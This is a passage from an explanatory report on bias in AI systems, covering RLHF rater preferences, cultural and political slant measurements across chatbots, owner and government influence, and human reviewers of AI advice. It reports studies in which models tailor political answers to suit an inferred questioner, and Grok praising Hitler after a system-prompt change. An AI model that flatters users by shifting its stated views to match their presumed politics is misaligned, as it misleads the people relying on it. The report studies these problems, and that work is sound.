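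Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, so a developer who could measure benefit would keep the information. But a rater's choice shows only which answer they prefer, not by how much. The reward model therefore learns only that 80 percent of people dislike the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) contains a similar proof.

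With more than two answers, the majority's favourite does not always get the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose there is also a mixed reply to the grieving user, with one line about faith and some practical advice. Of the raters, 55 percent rank the secular reply first, the mixed reply second and the religious reply last. The other 45 percent rank the mixed reply first, the religious reply second and the secular reply last. The secular reply beats each of the others 55 percent of the time, so its average is 55 percent. The mixed reply beats the secular one 45 percent of the time and the religious one every time, so its average is 72.5 percent and it gets the highest reward.

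If the developer had left out the religious reply, the secular reply would have won by 55 to 45. The choice of replies to compare can therefore decide the result even when nobody's opinion changes. Raters can also change the result by lying about their preferences. If the 55 percent pretended to like the mixed reply least, its average would fall to 45 percent and the secular reply would win.

A single reward is sometimes an adequate summary of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks answers by average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. They also warn that giving full weight to strong feelings could lead a chatbot to serve whichever group has the most extreme preferences.

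Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. For its dataset, Anthropic asked some raters to choose the more helpful answer and others to choose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 percent of these prompts. One trained on all the choices did so for 25.1 percent, because its training data didn't show which instruction each rater had followed.

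### Who the raters are

Whether raters should resemble the public depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. A company should then hire people who judge as its designers would, and it can overrule them freely. Raters may instead supply evidence, in which case the company needs doctors for medical questions and something like a poll to learn what a community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority to decide how the chatbot behaves, which Coyne thinks is plausible only if they are a representative sample of the population. A company that hires raters for the first role can't claim that its chatbot reflects "human values" in general.

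Early collections of preference ratings came from small groups. Zhang and colleagues count 115 raters for the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's collection. All the comparisons are in English, and each prompt had one rater. A single prolific rater could therefore noticeably affect a model trained on the collection.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group in late 2023: 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person talked with some of 21 chatbots, often about their values or a controversial subject, and scored the answers. They were paid £9 an hour. They all spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

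The ranking of the chatbots changed with the raters' location. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when Kirk and colleagues counted only raters in the United States. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among raters in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because random samples of 100 raters also produced quite different rankings. People in different places also asked about different things, and chatbots that did well on controversial subjects did not always do well on everyday ones.

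Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one chatbot for everybody. When they drew 100 raters only from the white members of their US sample, the chosen chatbot suited the whole population at least as well as one chosen by a representative 100. But it suited non-white people less well, which an average satisfaction score would have hidden. No chatbot was a majority favourite. Americans gave the most popular one the top score only 45 percent of the time when it appeared next to three others.

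Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, later built a larger collection called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people rated the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

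### Whether a rating records a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't have the preferences their ratings are assumed to record, and that people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters may make up an answer on the spot. They looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of such pairs in PRISM and in 36 percent in PluriHarms, a collection in which people rate how harmful a request is.

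Some of the differences were extreme. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. The PRISM rater's scores may have varied partly because raters scored up to four answers side by side, and a bland greeting can seem better or worse depending on the answers next to it.

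Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. This difference would not average out over many raters, as random inconsistency mostly would. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of the requests. A company that cleans its data this way would therefore also make its chatbot's standard of harm stricter, perhaps without intending to.

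It's unclear which verdicts are better. Inconsistent raters may really be more tolerant, or they may pick numbers carelessly, which would pull their averages towards the middle of the scale. The evidence on reworded requests also comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many quality judgments are stable, especially when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. When two requests meant the same thing, raters' scores were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time. The finding is a good reason to distrust close votes on values, but a much weaker reason to distrust ratings of whether code runs or a summary is accurate.

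Working conditions might also push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material under pressure could come to prefer different answers than they otherwise would, and that averaging their ratings would not remove a shift they share. They have a plan to test this hypothesis but no results yet.

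### How closely models match different populations

Early studies gave chatbots the same questionnaires that pollsters give people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one from 2024, in which Tao and colleagues compared the answers of five of OpenAI's GPT models with responses to national surveys. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

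Zhang and colleagues tested newer models with everyday requests instead of survey questions. They used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. A polling company recruited 15,000 people, representative of the five Community Alignment countries. Each person saw 20 requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among replies that leaned in different directions on these scales.

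Within every country, people's choices varied widely around a balanced middle, but in English nearly all of the 21 models' answers fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people had preferences within the models' range. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers and agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time. Errors at that rate could make the result less precise but are unlikely to make 21 models lean the same way.

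*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 countries. It measured the gap on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch). The table shows the average gap when the models answered in English with no mention of a country, and how it changed with different prompts. The English figure varies slightly between comparisons because models sometimes refused to answer.

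| Model | English, no country | Local language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36–0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.31–0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The models gave one answer per question, while a country's people are usually divided, so a gap of 0.3 does not mean that 30 percent of the answers were wrong. If 60 percent of a country says yes and 40 percent says no, a model that answers "yes" has a gap of 0.4 even though it gave the most common answer. The changes from one prompt to another are easier to interpret. Writing in the local language changed the models' answers but didn't bring them closer to local opinion on average, and it made Qwen's match worse. Asking for a prediction improved the match for all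 four models, so they evidently have information about other countries' values that they don't use by default. The improvement was greatest on religion, gender roles and work, but the models still did poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy.

Any such score also depends heavily on how the researchers ask. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible choices, varying the scenarios' subject and the role they asked the model to play. They also tested eleven of the models in Russian and with a different amount of randomness. These changes could move a model's score by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study of 14 models in which the values a model expressed on a questionnaire barely correlated with those in its free-text responses to situations.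 It is therefore fairly safe to say that one model is more secular than another, but not that a model "has the values of Sweden". Zhang and colleagues' results deserve more weight here than the questionnaires because the models they tested were responding to ordinary requests.

### Raters or pre-training

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model and can inherit values from it, as well as learn them from the raters whom developers hire to say what they prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every word in the model's vocabulary. Earlier work had found that, of two reward models the same developer had trained on the same ratings,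 the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

Across 54 versions of the same question, Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The difference was moderate, since words like "love" scored well with both families. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models before any post-training, so preference ratings can't have created it.

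They then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical ratings and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than many open collections contain. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two even after 100,000. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved more of the starting model. These experiments used small models and one-word answers, so they don't show how much the difference would change a chatbot's advice.

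They also explain differences between models better than they explain what models have in common. If pre-training makes Llama and Gemma lean in different directions, the secular lean of all 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study must come from something else, or from something shared in their pre-training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the South and people with less formal education. The secular lean of finished chatbots would suggest a different profile, so reward models and chatbots may differ, or the two tests may measure different things. Three of the seven reward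 models also came from the same project. Elle's comparison therefore shows a shared pattern but can't separate the raters' influence from that of pre-training.

Direct tests show that the choice of raters affects a model's answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that training on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than training on men's, and that training on liberals' ratings produced more emotional awareness than training on conservatives'. The differences were statistically clear but small, at 0.035 and 0.049 on the study's scales.

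*Value Drifts* offers a good explanation for why preference ratings have only small effects on chatbots' values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training and recorded the positions the models took on contested subjects. Most of the change came early, when the models learned from example answers, before they were trained on preference ratings. One Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points after training on a collection of real chatbot conversations. After training on a different collection, the neutral share barely changed, and the share in favour of immigration rose by 15 points. The first collection contained answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so the Llama model was learning from an older model to answer neutrally.

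Training on preferences usually changed these positions much less, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard collections expressed nearly the same values. For example, a rater who picks the clearer of two secular replies teaches the model about clarity. In one exception, a training method raised support for climate action by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built a collection of answer pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's positions.

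The answers a model offers therefore limit how much raters can influence it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, four answers from the same model to an everyday request included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 percent of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o as an artificial rater that always chose the answer closest to a given value, such as traditional values. With ordinary sets of answers, this rater hardly changed the models trained on its choices, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the more varied sets, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value about 70 to 90 percent of the time. A company that recruits raters from more countries but shows them the usual answers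 should expect little change in its chatbot's values.

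## Political slant from raters, documents, owners and governments

We can't tell from a chatbot's secular lean which political party its answers would favour. Some owners and governments have changed a chatbot's politics on purpose. Researchers need to measure political slant to check whether those changes worked, or whether a chatbot leans without anyone intending it, but the obvious way to measure it is unreliable.

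### One prompt, two opposite results

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), whom to vote for in each of 479 races. Convovo told the models: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time.

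Those percentages leave out refusals. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) went through Convovo's published data and reports that each model gave 1,437 answers, including refusals, or three per race. GPT refused 313 times and chose the Democrat 1,082 times, which is 75 percent of all its answers. Grok refused 375 times and chose the Republican 952 times, or 66 percent. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

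A forced choice also hides how strong a preference is. A model that rates the Democrat very slightly higher in every race will name the Democrat every time it has to pick one candidate, just as a strongly partisan model would. If a user asked it to compare the candidates instead, it might describe both fairly.

Grok's choices also depended on what it had read. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's web searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. This follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show that search alone made the difference. But Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access.

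The test still shows a difference between the models, because the same wording produced opposite results. A company that built a voting guide on either model could pass that model's lean on to voters. But the test poorly represents ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that users ask whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

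### Questionnaires and the imagined questioner

Many earlier tests used questionnaires, which also force a choice. The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz in which people agree or disagree with 62 statements. Chatbots usually score on the left. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that the chatbots' answers could change when researchers reworded the statements or let the models reply freely. A score near the centre can also mislead. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesises that the smallest models often score there because they barely respond to what the statements mean.

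A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. All six leaned left on the test and both sets of questions. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide Americans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time.

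Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats' fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. When the questioner was a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85 and 93 percent. When asked which answer a questioner who stated no politics wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. Most models also guessed that this person was a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models usually score as left-leaning partly because they tailor their answers to suit someone they infer is on the left.

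That is a plausible reading, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The models started on the left, so they had less room to move left than right. A model might also have treated the added sentence as a request to answer the way a conservative would. Either way, a questionnaire given once, with no information about the user, can't show what answers a conservative user will get.

### Mirror-image requests

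Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a test of whole answers instead of choices. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a model gets two versions of a request from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. Another model, the grader, compares the two replies. If one is three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair fails on "even-handedness". The grader also records whether each reply mentions opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

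Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 mostly American topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89 and Meta's Llama 4 on 66. Anthropic designed the test, and its own Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Anthropic also gave its models a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. That could have helped Claude, although Gemini still came first. GPT-5 also graded the replies and agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed polite replies that didn't do what the user had asked.

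Later scores are higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 the company reported 99 percent for its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that score. It ran its own 36 mirror-prompt pairs on two of the models, which passed 34 to 36 of them. That result is encouraging, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a pass rate of 99 percent from one of 92 percent.

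OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The questions about the US border include a neutral one about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and one that begins "Our country is being invaded". A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side only, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to this test but gives no scores for newer models.

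OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic puts the share of US Claude conversations that touch on politics, policy or social issues at 5.75 percent. If a similar share of ChatGPT responses were political, OpenAI's estimate would mean that at most about 1 in 575 political answers show signs of bias. The test also leaves out web search, which seems to have strongly affected Grok's choice of candidates.

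### What users and outside testers see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants compared the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names. Both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Stanford GSB, Hall's business school, reports that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Telling the models in one line to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans.

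Users can mistake an unwelcome fact for slant, so their judgments can't replace a check of accuracy. But Democrats also saw a Democratic slant, and they would have had little reason to object to facts that favored their own party.

Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a newer test that the Washington Post ran in June 2026. The models had to answer political questions in no more than 30 words, according to AInauten's news summary of the same title. The table's results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from AInauten, and those for Claude and Grok come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

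| Developer | Even-handed pairs, Anthropic, 2025 | Judgments of US users, 2025 | Washington Post, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Most neutral | Gemini 3.1 Pro: both sides in over 90% of answers |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Seen as neither extreme | Grok 4.3: only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Seen as neither extreme | Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments in 43%, both sides in 57% |
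| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | Most slanted | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments in 80% |

Google did best and OpenAI worst of these four developers in all three tests. This agreement is better evidence than any single score because the tests had different designers and methods. The 80 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary conversations, because a 30-word limit leaves little room to present a second side.

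OpenAI's GPT looked quite different in a Swedish test. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes how six models wrote about 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. Researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parties. GPT mostly wrote neutral texts, and five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok deviated significantly from it on migration, crime and gender. The tasks may explain GPT's better result. The reference point may also explain it, because the middle of Swedish politics is to the left of the American middle on issues such as public health care.

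### Leaning without anyone's intent

A model's political slant comes partly from the documents it learns from. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained small language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' Political Compass scores tended to move towards the politics of the texts. Hate speech detectors built on the left-trained models were somewhat better at spotting attacks on minorities, and those built on the right-trained models were better at spotting attacks on white people and men. The political mix of the documents therefore affected the models even on a task that didn't involve giving an opinion.

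Current models can also show a political slant in such tasks. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2 percent of "Far Left" content but only 2.0 percent of "Far Right" content. An aggregator that used such labels to balance its front page would get the balance wrong.

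Reward models, which score answers during training, can have a political slant even if their training data contain almost no politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used everyday and scientific facts to train reward models to score true statements above false ones. They then used the models to score pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topic. The left-wing statements scored higher on average, particularly on climate, energy and labour unions. The slant was weakest, or even reversed, on taxes and the death penalty.

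One explanation is that left-wing statements on some topics more closely resemble what reference works present as fact. Another is that the reward models leaned left from the start, since they begin as copies of language models and, as Christian and colleagues found, keep some of their values. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, training a reward model on facts isn't enough to keep politics out of it. Instructions may not help much either. Elle prompted reward models to favour particular groups' views and found no sign that this corrected their biases.

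### Owners who change the instructions

Companies can also shape a chatbot's politics on purpose. They write the system prompt, the guidelines that raters follow and the principles that training rewards, and they decide which documents to filter out of the training data. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude during training for answers that fit a written list of traits. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

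Such adjustments can overshoot in either direction. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google said it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

Grok is the best-documented case of a slant to the right. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI, in its training material, told the workers who rated Grok's answers to watch for "woke ideology". That month users also found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts.

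In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and blamed separate, older instructions that made Grok copy the tone of the posts it answered. Changing one line of a system prompt may therefore have effects far beyond what the person changing it intended, and those effects reach every user at once.

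The changes moved Grok to the right, but unevenly. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions and found that by July 2025 more than half of the answers had moved right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. In the Washington Post's test a year later, Grok still gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that xAI probably trained Grok on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers.

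### Chinese rules and state media

China's government sets requirements for chatbot content. Rules in force since August 2023 require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to undermine state power. A 2024 technical document, which a national standard later built on, set numerical thresholds for these duties. If more than 5 percent of a sample from a source is illegal or harmful, the developer must not train on that source. The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should refuse.

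The model must also answer at least 95 percent of another set of questions, including some about China's political system and history. A company therefore has to train its chatbot to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government and chose which narratives to test, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

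In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had models from several countries describe thousands of political figures in English and Chinese, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with both the developer's region and the language. Descriptions of critics of Beijing, such as the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, were rated more favourable in English than in Chinese, even when the same model wrote both. In a later version of the study, the researchers used all six official languages of the United Nations and also found differences among American models on progressive values, and between Chinese models aimed at users abroad and those aimed at users at home.

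Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and their colleagues found many passages from Chinese state-coordinated media in a large open collection of training text. When they trained a small model further on such material, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models were also more favourable to that government in Chinese than in English. The documents available in each language can explain this difference, which a company's rules for its own model can't easily explain. A government that controls its country's press can influence foreign chatbots without contacting the companies that make them, because state media are free to copy while much independent journalism is behind paywalls.

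### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order applies only to models that agencies buy, but a company that sells to both the government and the public has a reason to make one version that suits both.

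Supporters of the order can point to Gemini's historical pictures, which it uses as an example. Critics note that the order requires neutrality but singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to exclude. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would push chatbots to the right.

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was initially unclear how a company could prove that it complied. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued implementing rules that require agencies to put the two principles into contracts, obtain documents about how the model works and how people may use it, and give users a way to report biased answers. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The rules set no standard test or pass mark, so companies' own tests have become useful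 evidence of compliance. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's publication of its test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no chatbot can be fully neutral. Every answer includes some facts and leaves out others, and many terms are associated with one side, such as "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" for the same person. Refusing to answer also helps whichever side benefits from leaving the question unanswered. Aiming for the midpoint between parties doesn't solve the problem, because it varies by country and changes over time, as the Swedish results suggest.

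Fisher and colleagues propose ways for developers to come closer to neutrality, and a paired test is a practical way to check some of them. A tester can see that a model wrote a good essay for one side of the immigration debate and a careless one for the other without knowing which policy is correct.

But the results depend on which pairs the developer chooses. A developer that includes only disputes between Democrats and Republicans won't learn how its model treats socialists or libertarians. Some pairs should also get unequal replies. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, two equally strong replies would mislead the first user. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate as well as even-handed, so a perfect score for even-handedness on such pairs would be a bad sign.

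Developers could instead declare a chatbot's values openly and let people choose, as readers choose newspapers. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* says this could produce either healthy competition between informed political views or a media system that a few billionaires control. Users would at least know what they were getting if the label were accurate, but so far it may not be. The social media platform Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on Christian values and conservative principles. The Decoder reports that in a Washington Post test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

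### Checking a company against its published principles

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training that describes how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic cites the constitution as the source of its principle that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT should be objective by default.

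Outsiders can use such a document to tell whether a model's political slant is a fault or a policy. If Claude writes a much weaker essay for one party than for another, a critic can show that this breaks Anthropic's own rule. Critics can also object to the rule itself. Anthropic has also published its paired prompts and its instructions to the grader, so anyone can repeat the test on a new model. The company says three outside organisations are working with it to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

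Outsiders can't use the document to check which texts Anthropic filtered out, how its raters or grading models applied the principles, or how much weight even-handedness got when it conflicted with another aim. They can measure a remaining slant but usually can't trace it to a cause. Published system prompts may also omit some of the instructions a model receives. Begeek reports that Convovo's researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some requests to Grok.

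The published standard may not apply to the product someone is using. Anthropic's political guidelines cover its own apps, and businesses that build on Claude can set different values within Anthropic's usage policy. A voter who uses a campaign's or a newspaper's chatbot would also need to see that organisation's instructions to know what standard the chatbot is meant to follow.

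## The human reviewer who follows, rejects or selectively uses AI advice

At many employers, courts and public agencies, a staff member reviews the system's output before it takes effect, a safeguard that chatbot users lack. A good reviewer can catch a bias that came from the labels, the target or the raters.

Reviewers can accept biased advice, or reject fair advice and substitute their own biased judgment. They can also override the tool in one group's favour more often than in another's, which is harder to notice.

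Researchers often attribute the acceptance of bad advice to *automation bias*, which means trusting a machine despite contrary evidence. A reviewer who follows advice because it is usually right doesn't necessarily have this bias. *Selective reliance* means following advice more often when it agrees with one's own beliefs or preferences. If those preferences concern a group of people, the reviewer will override advice more often for some groups than for others.

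### How a fair tool can lead to unequal decisions

Suppose a tool recommends detention for 40 percent of the defendants in each of two groups, A and B, and judges then decide. The judges release 30 percent of the flagged defendants in group A but only 15 percent of those in group B. They also detain 10 percent of the unflagged defendants in group A and 20 percent of those in group B.

| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
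|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 40 | 40 |
| Judge releases despite the recommendation | 12 | 6 |
| Judge detains without a recommendation | 6 | 12 |
| In detention after the judge's decision | 34 | 46 |

The tool treated the groups equally, but the judges' detention rate was 12 percentage points higher for group B. Half of that gap arose because the judges released fewer of the flagged people in group B, and half because they detained more of the people in that group whom the tool had not flagged.

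To detect the problem, an auditor has to compare people who got the same recommendation, and count overrides towards release separately from those towards detention. Several ordinary checks would miss it. An audit of the tool would show no gap, and the total override rate is 18 per 100 defendants in each group. The release rates are 66 and 54 percent, a ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

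The gap doesn't prove that the judges are biased, since they may know things about individual defendants that the tool doesn't use. Outcomes after release can help settle this. If released defendants from group B stayed out of trouble more often than those from group A with the same recommendation, the judges were probably holding group B to a stricter standard.

### Professionals with a fair tool or a discriminatory one

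Gaudeul and colleagues, who built the hiring model that graded applicants 115 and 269, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory tool. For this European Commission study, they recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire for the sums task. The bankers chose whom to lend to, knowing that the loan would triple in value and the borrower would then decide how much to pay back. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

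The researchers randomly assigned a third of the professionals to work alone, a third to use a fair tool that ignored gender and nationality, and a third to use a discriminatory tool that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. They told users which kind of tool they had and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals followed the two tools equally often, and neither very closely. When a tool graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever tool they had. That advantage is probably exaggerated, because the tools were trained on these same applicants.

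This weak influence still changed who lost out. The professionals favoured women when they worked without a tool, lost that preference with the fair tool, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. They also favoured Germans when working alone, but the fair tool did not correct this. The discriminatory tool also led to choices that put Italians at a disadvantage.

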